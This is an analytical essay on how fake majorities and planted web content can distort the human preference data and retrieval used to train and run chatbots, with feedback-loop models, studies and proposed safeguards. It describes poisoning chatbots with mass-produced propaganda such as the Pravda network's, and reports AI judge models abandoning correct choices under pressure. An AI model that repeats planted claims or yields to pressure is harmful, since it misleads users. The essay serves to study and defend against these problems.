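shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

The one-off bias is how far one round of editing would move the average starting opinion. Suppose the average is 0.50, the AI pulls towards 0.70, and *m* is 0.9. One edit then moves the average by 0.02. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the long-run shift is about 0.038, nearly twice as large. With a stubbornness of 0.1 it is about 0.095, and with 0.6 it is only 0.0125, less than the effect of one edit. The network therefore amplifies the one-off bias only if people give enough weight to what they read.

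Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, based on their measurements of Gemma 3's edits. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion started out nearly balanced and the AI favoured the smaller side. A shift among raters also does the most damage under these conditions.

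The simulation used a real network with invented opinions and levels of stubbornness. It also assumes that adopters use the same AI for every post and that readers take each edited post at face value. In 2026, LinkedIn dropped a button for improving posts that it had offered for more than two years. Most importantly for preference data, the AI in the simulation never learns from the opinions it has changed.

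### A formula for repeated training

The simplest way to add retraining is to suppose that a campaign shifts raters by *s* points in every round of data collection, and that a fraction *g* of any shift comes back through the trained model into the next round. The total shift then tends towards:

*s* + *gs* + *g*²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *g*), if *g* is below 1

When *g* is 0.2, the total shift is 1.25 times the original, and when *g* is 0.5, it is twice the original. The table applies this to the middle scenario from the previous calculations, in which a fake majority moves the rating pool by 1.5 points.

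| *g* | Shift in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.5 |

Reversing a 55% majority takes more than 5 points, so in this scenario *g* would have to exceed 0.7. At a *g* of 1 or more, the shift would keep growing until something outside the formula stopped it. If *g* is below 1 and the campaign stops, the shift shrinks to a fraction *g* of its size each round and eventually disappears.

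*Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) reports a compatible result from a fuller model, in which a platform repeatedly learns people's opinions and shows them matching content. If the platform only echoes what it has learned, and everyone is equally connected and equally easy to influence, people become more alike but their average opinion doesn't change. If the platform keeps pushing one person towards a fixed position, others follow, and they move further the more people rely on the platform.

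Nobody knows the value of *g* for a deployed chatbot. It is roughly the product of three quantities: how many points the model's answers move for each point of shift among raters, what share of the next raters have read those answers, and how many points their opinions move for each point of change in the answers. With a β of 0.1, a 1.5-point shift among raters on a near-even question changed the model's answers by about 8 points, so the first quantity is about 5. If a fifth of the next raters had asked the model about rent caps, and their support moved by a tenth of a point for each point of change in its answers, *g* would be about 0.1. If half had asked and the effect on their support was twice as strong, *g* would be about 0.5. With a β of 1, both values of *g* would be about a fifth as large.

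To measure *g*, a developer could randomly give users one of two versions of a model that differ on a contested subject, collect ratings from both groups weeks later, and train a new model on each group's ratings. Outsiders can't run this experiment. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026) used artificial retraining loops because real preference data from working products are inaccessible, and found that preference bias grew in those loops.

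### A loop measured with real people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to a model and then to other people. They showed 50 people groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then judged more faces, seeing the model's answer after giving their own. Before they saw any of the model's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began seeing them, the share of "more sad" among their own first answers rose to 56.3% on average and to 61.4% in the last block.

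A bias of 3 points in the first group therefore became about 6 points in the second, which gives a *g* of about 2 in the formula. The bias did not grow when people took the model's place in the middle of the chain.

The figure is far too high to apply to most preference data. Every participant saw the model's answers 300 times and had little other way to learn the task. If only one rater in ten had been exposed, the same effect would give a *g* of about 0.2. The researchers also did not train a second model on the second group's answers, and judging faces is very different from judging a housing policy.

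Noise in the labels explains the model's larger bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every group sad, because it could best predict those labels by always choosing the more common one. Ratings on contested subjects are often inconsistent, as PRISM's repeated questions showed, so a reward model may be more likely to pick up a small bias that raters share there than on questions with clear answers.

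### What may keep the loop weak

Outside the laboratory, people have other sources of information. If the city adopts the rent cap, tenants will see what happens to their rents, whatever a chatbot tells them. Raters also talk to friends and read newspapers, and someone who rates answers for one company may use another company's chatbot. All of this lowers *g*. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on models that change the data they later learn from, describes a proof that retraining stabilizes if earlier models generated a small enough share of the new data.

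Slower retraining may help too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) modelled an AI that learns from a population's beliefs and feeds a summary back to it. When the AI updated too quickly, almost no way of weighting people's beliefs reliably improved what the population learned across a range of plausible social networks. Reliable improvement became possible when the AI updated more slowly, or when several local systems each learned from a particular community or topic.

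Having several developers is a less dependable protection, because users may sort themselves by politics. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when paid for accurate answers. The researchers then trained two copies of each of three open models on artificial feedback based on real survey answers, one copy with a 90% Democratic audience and the other with a 90% Republican audience. On new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12–41% of the time, depending on the model.

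A campaign aimed at one party could therefore concentrate its effect on the model that party's supporters use, and *g* could be high for that model even if it was low on average. The 90% split is a stress test, and nobody has shown that users would notice the differences between models and switch because of them. In a single smaller test, drawing all the feedback from the general population cut the disagreement between the copies from 31.9% to 3.8%. Pooling would dilute a campaign that reached only one party's users, but it would also spread the remaining effect to every model trained on the shared data.

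### Whether opinion could become locked in

The feedback formula assumes that opinions recover once a campaign ends, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a false belief could become permanent. In the paper's mathematical model, each person gathers evidence about some quantity and consults an AI that learns from everyone. The AI treats people's beliefs as independent evidence, and people treat the AI's answers the same way, even though those answers already reflect their own beliefs. Both therefore count the same evidence repeatedly, and everyone becomes more confident than they should be.

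A group of *N* − 1 people and one AI settles on a false belief if (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is above 1, where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. (These are unrelated to the stubbornness λ.) With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. The product is similar to *g*, but it describes growing confidence rather than a shift in opinion.

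This condition may be harder to meet than it sounds, because it assumes that trust stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may give a poll of 5 million people less weight than a talk with five friends. The people in the model also never talk to one another or check whether the AI's evidence is independent of their own.

Their evidence from real use is mixed. They measured how the variety of ideas in users' messages changed over time in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when the site switched to newer versions of the models, as the hypothesis predicts if each version has learned from users' earlier messages. However, when the researchers followed heavy users individually, only two of six measures showed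 a significant fall. They call the evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. Evidence that users ask about a narrower range of subjects also does not show that they have become unable to change their minds.

A simulation in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the length of a campaign might affect how much it shifts opinion. The campaign consisted of 80 AI agents with a fixed position, placed among 200 "human-like" agents, which were language models with profiles based on Reddit users' past posts. On abortion, when the 80 agents left after 10 of the 50 rounds, the share of the population holding their position ended up only 1 percentage point higher than without a campaign. When they left after 30 rounds, it ended up 5.5 points higher.

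When the campaigners were present throughout, their side gained 33.2 points on capitalism and 0.5 on feminism. He et al. attribute the difference to a weaker consensus on capitalism. But without the campaign, 89.4% of the simulated population favoured capitalism and 79.5% favoured feminism, so the larger majority shifted more. This conflicts with the expectation that large majorities are harder to shift, though it may reflect how language models play Reddit users more than how the public behaves.

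A less dramatic kind of lock-in seems more plausible. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes an aligned model as an anchor that follows its users' past values. If a developer trained a model on ratings from the month of the rent-cap campaign and then didn't update it for a year, the model would keep presenting the cap as mainstream after the raters had changed their minds. Training on new ratings would correct this, provided they came from people who had not simply adopted the model's view.

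### Planted text that bypasses raters

Fake opinion can also reach a chatbot through its training text or the web pages it searches before answering, without changing any ratings. Unlike a campaign aimed at voters, this needs hardly any human readers. The best-known case is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. The Decoder reports that one of the network's many sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Sadeghi cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) lists Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers among the sources the network copies.

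In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. This figure does not apply to political questions in general, because NewsGuard chose only stories the network had promoted.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a later and small audit, found little evidence that the network had manipulated the chatbots. It attributes their occasional references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined how chatbots cite Russian state media. According to a summary by Ridl, it found that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek cited propaganda outlets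 more often than Gemini did, and that questions about NATO or peace talks drew far more such links than questions about Ukrainian refugees. It also concluded that data voids allow propaganda into chatbots' answers.

The two explanations are compatible, since an operator can deliberately fill a void, but they imply different risks. If volume alone were enough, planted text could influence chatbots' answers on any subject. If chatbots rely on propaganda mainly when they find nothing better, planted text should have little effect on a subject that thousands of reputable sources cover. The later audits favour the second explanation, though all of these tests were small or narrow and the chatbots have changed since.

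Much has been written about rent control in general, but there may be little about a vote on a cap in one mid-sized city. A few hundred fake comments and articles could then make up much of what a chatbot finds when a user asks what residents think, and the chatbot might report that most residents support the cap. A rater who used the chatbot to check Answer B would find the answer's framing confirmed, so the planted text could still affect the preference data.

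When a chatbot gets a false claim from a search, the company can improve the next answer by blocking the site. Blocking the site will not remove a claim the model learned in training, so the company may have to retrain the model or correct it some other way. Auditors who record only the chatbot's answers cannot always tell where a claim came from.

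## Collecting human preferences that fake majorities distort less

If the renter in the rent-cap example sincerely prefers Answer B, a developer needs a reason to treat her choice as faulty. Whether the fake comments contaminated her choice depends partly on what the developer wants human judgments for.

### When a sincere view counts as contaminated

One view is that a developer should record the preferences people have now. Everyone picks up political opinions from parents, friends and newspapers, and a developer that discards views with a disreputable history has to decide which histories are disreputable, and could easily end up discarding the views it dislikes. If a campaign has raised support for the cap from 45% to 52%, a survey that reports 52% is accurate.

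The rival view is that a judgment is tainted if the person who made it would withdraw it after learning that the crowd was fake. Suppose someone tells the renter that one operator wrote all hundred comments. If she is no longer sure about Answer B, her choice depended on how many people seemed to support it, but if an argument about the cost of moving still convinces her, her choice depended on that argument.

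This withdrawal test handles ordinary persuasion well, because a good argument stays good whoever wrote it. It also allows for genuine moral change. A person who comes to accept same-sex marriage after seeing how many neighbours support it has no reason to withdraw that opinion, because the neighbours are real. People who would keep their opinion pass the test on either view, so the dispute is only about people who would withdraw theirs.

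The test becomes unreliable when influence changes what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a man called Bob who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. The system shows them anyway, and Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more of them. If asked, he will now approve of what happened. A test that relies on his present judgment would therefore fail to flag the most successful manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that most people would welcome, so a record of preferences before and after can't by itself distinguish manipulation from growth.

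Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should satisfy when preferences change, and find problems with all of them. Satisfying people's original preferences can hold them to opinions they have outgrown. Satisfying their final preferences rewards an AI for making people easier to please, and Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF comes close to this, because raters judge answers after reading them. Another rule uses the preferences people would have developed without the AI, but this gives up the chance to change those preferences for the better, as a tutor or therapist is meant to do. The most cautious rule allows an AI to act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing, and this often rules out acting at all.

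In their examples the AI influences people, whereas in the rent-cap case a third party does. The developer still faces a similar choice among ratings from before the campaign, ratings from after it, and an estimate of what people would think if it had never happened.

Kanwal and Tran hold that AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences, and propose limits on how they do it. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires that people approve of the course of events when they look back on it, so Bob would pass. Another limits how far and how fast a system moves people's preferences compared with some baseline. A third, epistemic integrity, requires that a system not increase the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. It does not cover moral disagreement.

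Epistemic integrity looks like the most useful definition for fake majorities, because "most residents support the cap" is a factual claim. A developer can treat the renter's choice as contaminated to the extent that it depends on a false belief about how many people agree, without deciding whether rent caps are a good idea. Under this definition, opinions that rest on sound arguments from fake accounts don't count as contaminated. That seems right, though invented experiences, such as those of the landlord who supports the cap, are factual errors too.

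How much the contamination matters depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's judgment, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Coyne does not discuss fake majorities, but the distinction has fairly clear implications for them.

| Raters' job | What a fake majority damages |
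|---|---|
| Apply the developer's standards | Consistency with those standards, which the developer can restore by overruling the raters |
| Supply evidence about a fact | Independence, so that agreement among raters looks like stronger evidence than it is |
| Supply evidence about public opinion | Little, unless the campaign reached raters more than it reached the public |
| Decide on the public's behalf | The information behind the decision, which gives the raters a reason to decide again |

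OpenAI's InstructGPT work mostly fits the first row. Coyne quotes its researchers as writing "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Early work at Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence. Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear, so one rater may apply company policy while another speaks for the community.

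The case for recording current preferences is therefore strong in an opinion survey, but much weaker when a developer asks raters whether an answer is accurate or balanced, because a false belief about public support can make their judgments wrong.

### Keeping the crowd out of the task

The simplest safeguard is to collect each person's answer privately before showing any tally, so the tally can't influence it. Deutsch and Gerard's students rarely followed the false majority after writing down their own answers, and in the Zurich estimation experiment, people's answers quickly became more alike when they could see one another's. Lee and Lee suggest that software wait to show agreement when opinions converge quickly, though they did not test this and warn that such delays add to people's workload.

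Hiding tallies takes little effort. A developer can switch off the results display in Polis, hide earlier ratings and avoid discussing live examples with raters as a group. Coyne notes that Anthropic's early project kept a Slack channel where researchers and raters discussed hard cases. Such a channel helps people apply rules consistently, but it also lets a few confident people set the group's opinion.

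The wording of the question also affects how much fake majorities distort the data. Coyne considers "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" a suitable question when a developer wants evidence about community standards. But if a campaign has misled a rater about what the community thinks, the rater's answer will carry that error directly into the data. Asking for the rater's own view instead keeps the error from entering the data directly.

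Neither precaution undoes the influence of comments that people have already spent a month reading. Most paid rating is probably private already, so the precautions would help most in public votes and online deliberation.

Random sampling of the population protects against a different problem, people choosing themselves as participants. An operator can't sign up fifty supporters for a survey whose organisers pick the participants at random. Random selection also keeps the proportion of heavily exposed people in the sample close to the proportion in the public. This could matter a great deal if online workers read far more comments than other people, which nobody has measured. Coyne also sees random or representative selection as what could give raters any authority to decide on the public's behalf.

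Sampling can't remove a shift shared across respondents, though. Its cost also makes it better suited to a survey about a few important rules than to the thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model.

### Asking people what they think others think

A developer can ask raters which answer they choose, and then what percentage of other raters they expect to choose each answer. The second question measures perceived consensus directly.

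*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses both answers to correct mistaken majority votes. Its "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people answer "yes" because they know it is a large, historic city. Those who answer "no" probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict many "yes" votes. Fewer people vote "yes" than predicted, so the rule selects "no", which is correct.

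Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by treating each person's vote as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands on "yes" 60% of the time if Philadelphia is not the capital and 90% of the time if it is. People know these two percentages but not which case is real, so they predict a "yes" vote between 60% and 90%. The actual "yes" vote is therefore below the average prediction if the correct answer is "no", and above it if the correct answer is "yes".

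In tests on 490 questions that had right answers, covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% in the general knowledge study, the only one that used workers from MTurk.

Suppose now that 52% of raters choose Answer B in the rent-cap comparison, but on average they predict that 65% will.

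| | Actual share | Predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 48% | 35% | +13 points |
| Answer B | 52% | 65% | −13 points |

Answer A is surprisingly popular, so the rule would select it. The 13-point gap is useful to a developer because it means raters overestimate support for B. A campaign would produce such a gap if it inflated perceived consensus more than it changed people's own views.

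But the gap can't settle which answer is better. The proof behind the rule assumes that one answer is right given the available evidence, and that each vote carries private information about which one. Whether a chatbot should treat rent caps as mainstream or present both sides is partly a question of value, and no fact like the location of a state capital decides it. The proof also assumes that people have a realistic idea of how others would vote depending on which answer is right, and a fake majority distorts that idea. The developer would overrule a 52% majority by selecting A, only because the members of that majority had misjudged one another.

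An operator who wanted A to win could also exploit the rule by flooding local news sites with clumsy support for B, hoping to raise raters' predictions of support for B without persuading anybody. If raters predicted 65% for B, B would need more than 65% of the votes to win.

Even as a warning, the gap between actual and predicted support is ambiguous. Real people can create it if one side comments more, as conservatives did under the posts that Donati and Song studied. A campaign can also leave no gap, for example if it raises both actual and predicted support for B from 45% to 52%. A developer would learn more by comparing the gap with the gaps on similar questions that no campaign had affected.

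Raters might also give dishonest predictions to help their favourite answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying raters with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards both accurate predictions and the rater's own answer. The reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. In the example, this is about 0.32 for A and −0.22 for B. A rater who suspected that support for B was inflated could therefore earn more by choosing A, whatever they really preferred. Paying only for accurate predictions, as Donati and Song did, looks safer for questions of value.

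### Showing verified figures to a random half

If raters overestimate support for the cap, a developer could tell them the real figure, which is called norm correction. Showing the figure to a randomly chosen half of the raters would measure its effect. If 53% of the uninformed half and 48% of the informed half choose B, the information lowered the share choosing B by about 5 points.

There is little direct evidence that norm correction would work on preference data, and no known experiment has tested it on people who rate chatbot answers. The nearest support from work on changing preferences comes from Kanwal and Tran, who report that in their earlier research, correcting students' inaccurate folk theories changed the students' educational preferences. In Donati and Song's survey, perceived consensus did not explain all of the change in attitudes, so correcting that perception would probably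 leave some of the influence in place.

If raters learn the true figure, for example that 70% of residents support a policy, some may follow the real majority just as others followed the fake one. The experiment can't separate this influence from the correction of a false belief, so a developer shouldn't assume that the informed half's answers are their true preferences. It is better to treat a large difference between the halves as a sign that answers to the question depend on what raters believe other people think.

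A developer who uses poll figures also needs to know how the pollster reached its respondents, as Median Strategies' fake polls show. Even a genuine poll will include people whom the campaign has already persuaded.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference on a near-even question, the experiment needs about 1,600 raters in each half. Detecting a 1.5-point difference, like the shift in the middle scenario for reward models, takes about 17,000 in each half. Combining several related questions would reduce these numbers only if the campaign affected all of them in the same direction.

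### Comparing answers with a dated baseline

A developer that asks the same questions every few months can see when opinion moves. At least one survey must come from before a campaign starts, since nobody can reconstruct earlier opinion afterwards. Surveying places the campaign did not target also helps, for comparison.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with the campaign | 45% prefer B | 52% | +7 points |
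| Similar cities | 46% | 48% | +2 points |

The other cities suggest that about 2 points of the change would have happened anyway, which leaves 5 points to explain. Carroll and colleagues want to compare how preferences changed with how they would have changed without the influence, and this is a rough version of that comparison. It can't prove that the campaign was responsible, because people may have genuinely changed their minds after, say, a local landlord evicted fifty families in March. With 1,000 new people in each of the four surveys, the margin of error on the remaining 5 points is also about 6 points either way.

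Asking the same people again can reduce random error if their answers are fairly stable, but PRISM's participants often contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small set of questions to measure how much a person's answers normally vary, and argue that even a modest number of repeats would help. A developer could repeat questions within a single wave and then check whether answers change more between waves.

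The baseline is safest when used to detect unexplained changes in people's answers. If a developer kept training on January's answers because June's looked suspicious, it would risk the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues associate with original preferences. A better response to an unexplained jump is to look for a campaign and collect more data before changing the model.

### Waiting for the influence to fade

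A developer that detects a campaign while it is running can postpone data collection on that subject. The best evidence for waiting comes from *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014). Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces on an 8-point scale, and after each rating they saw what was supposedly the average score from 200 other students (Association for Psychological Science, *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*). The 22 students rated the faces again after 1, 3 or 7 days or 3 months (MindBlog, *An opinion due to social conformity lasts only a few days*, 2014). The group's opinion affected their judgments for no more than three days.

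The effect lasted for days, which suggests that students' private judgments had changed, because politeness is unlikely to last that long. But three days is a poor guide to how long the influence would last in the rent-cap case. A student saw one number for each of 280 unfamiliar faces, whereas the renter spent a month reading comments on a subject that affects her, and may have repeated them to friends. Levitan and Verhulst found that political attitudes stayed changed after people met a unanimous group, so at least some political influence may last longer.

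A short delay in collection does little harm if nothing depends on the date. But it works only against campaigns that somebody has noticed, and an operator could stop a developer from ever collecting data on a subject by running a cheap campaign continuously. The developer could avoid this by setting a fixed limit on the delay and then comparing the new data with the baseline.

### Asking for reasons

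Asking raters to explain their choices can expose some conformity, as when someone writes "everyone here wants this." But it may miss other cases, because people can't reliably report what shaped their judgments.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 Prolific workers compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

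The rejected answer appeared alone, so some people may have forgotten which text they chose, and others may have noticed without objecting. Still, many wrote a plausible defence of a choice they had never made. The renter could also sincerely explain that Answer B is clearer, without knowing that the comments had influenced her.

The experiment also raises a problem for the withdrawal test, in which a developer tells raters that a crowd was fake and asks whether they want to change their answers. People who defend a choice they never made may also defend one that a fake crowd produced. Wu cites earlier work in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. The number who withdraw therefore probably underestimates the number whom the crowd influenced.

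Raters who are asked to write reasons may also have a chatbot write them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 reported seeing answers written by a language model. Researchers can miss chatbot use or suspect it wrongly, so this figure doesn't show how common it is. Still, a developer that counts appeals to popularity in raters' explanations may partly be counting appeals written by a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

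### Changing how the answers count

Other safeguards leave the questions alone and change the arithmetic. One limits the weight of respondents whose answers are closely correlated, on the grounds that fifty copies of an opinion provide little more information than one. If *n* people's answers have an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent people they are worth:

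effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Fifty fake accounts with a correlation of 0.9 would count as about 1.1 people. But members of real communities also agree with one another. Fifty disabled users with a correlation of 0.3 on accessibility questions would count as about three people, although each has an independent need. If raters are meant to represent the public, it is hard to justify reducing real people's votes because they agree. The weights also don't help when a campaign has moved everyone by a similar amount, because no group stands out. A sudden rise in correlation should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic discount.

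Strategyproof aggregation aims to stop raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case, for example by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody.

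Making a method strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can greatly reduce its benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with *k* raters, any such method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. They rely on a result in voting theory that a rule nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed person decide or choose between two fixed options. The first works badly if that person disagrees with everyone else, and the second if both options are poor. This worst-case limit does not mean that a method with 1,000 raters would usually perform a thousand times worse than the best possible.

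Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates a separate reward function for each rater, takes the median of each part across raters, and then chooses cautiously given the uncertainty. Under restrictive assumptions, raters gain little by lying, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. The method needs many varied ratings from each person, which real datasets often lack.

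A median limits the effect of exaggeration but not of sincere changes in opinion. Suppose nine people score Answer B at 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, so both the mean and the median are 50. If the last person exaggerates and reports 100, the mean rises to 53.3 but the median stays at 50. If a fake majority changes everyone's sincere opinion by 5 points upward, both rise to 55. The renter has nothing to gain from misreporting and reports her changed opinion honestly, so even a perfectly strategyproof method would count it in full.

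### Written principles and AI feedback

A developer could also rely less on raters by writing principles and having an AI model apply them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a procedure in which the model receives instructions, a text and two numbered responses. The developer then uses the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word to represent the preference. The instructions can be as short as a single question about which response is better or as detailed as a guide for human raters.

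Having a model judge answers by a set of principles keeps raters' recent reading out of the comparisons. It also makes errors easier to study, because a developer can change one principle and have the model judge the same answers again, which isn't possible with people who have since read more news. A campaign for rent caps has no obvious way to change a general rule about giving each side's best arguments, though it could still affect whether people think the policy is contested.

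The bias still does not disappear. The principles reflect the views of whoever wrote them, and Coyne points out that a model applying them relies on its training text for what the words mean and how they are used. Its judgment of whether an answer is "balanced" may therefore reflect community standards as they appeared online, including any fake opinion in that text. Human ratings may also have shaped the model during earlier training. A single model that labels a million comparisons applies the same slant to all of them, and using several models may not help much, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly lean the same way.

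AI judges can also abandon their choices easily under pressure. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between answers, then pressed them to reconsider. Among the thirteen with usable results, the median model abandoned its choice 91.4% of the time. Nine of the fifteen almost always objected when Wu calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, so most could identify their original choice but abandoned it anyway. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a normal training run does not involve pressing the judge to reconsider. But a user's message that claims overwhelming public support for a policy might have a similar, if weaker, effect, and developers should test for it.

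### The measures in order of evidence and cost

The list below ranks the measures by the strength of their evidence relative to their cost. The ranking is a judgment, because no known study has compared the measures on preference data.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers before any tally | Strong, from conformity experiments | Very low | Does nothing about earlier exposure |
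| Own view plus an estimate of others' | Good on factual questions | Low | Shows a false consensus, not its cause |
| Random samples of the population | Strong against self-selection | High | Leaves a common shift in place |
| Repeated surveys with a baseline | Sound in principle, untested here | Medium to high | Can't separate a campaign from real events |
| Written principles with AI feedback | Good as a training method, untested here | Low per label | Inherits bias from the writers and the model |
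| Verified figures for a random half | Indirect | Medium | True figures also influence people |
| Delay during a campaign | One small experiment on faces, with conflicting political evidence | Low, except in time | Requires detection |
| Lower weight for correlated answers | Mainly theoretical | Low | Penalises real communities |
| Written reasons | Mostly discouraging | Medium | People often can't explain their choices |
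| Strategyproof aggregation | Proofs under strict assumptions | High | Addresses lying, not sincere influence |

A developer can make private answers the default for every question and ask only a small share of raters about others' views. The expensive surveys make most sense for political questions on which opinion is almost evenly split.
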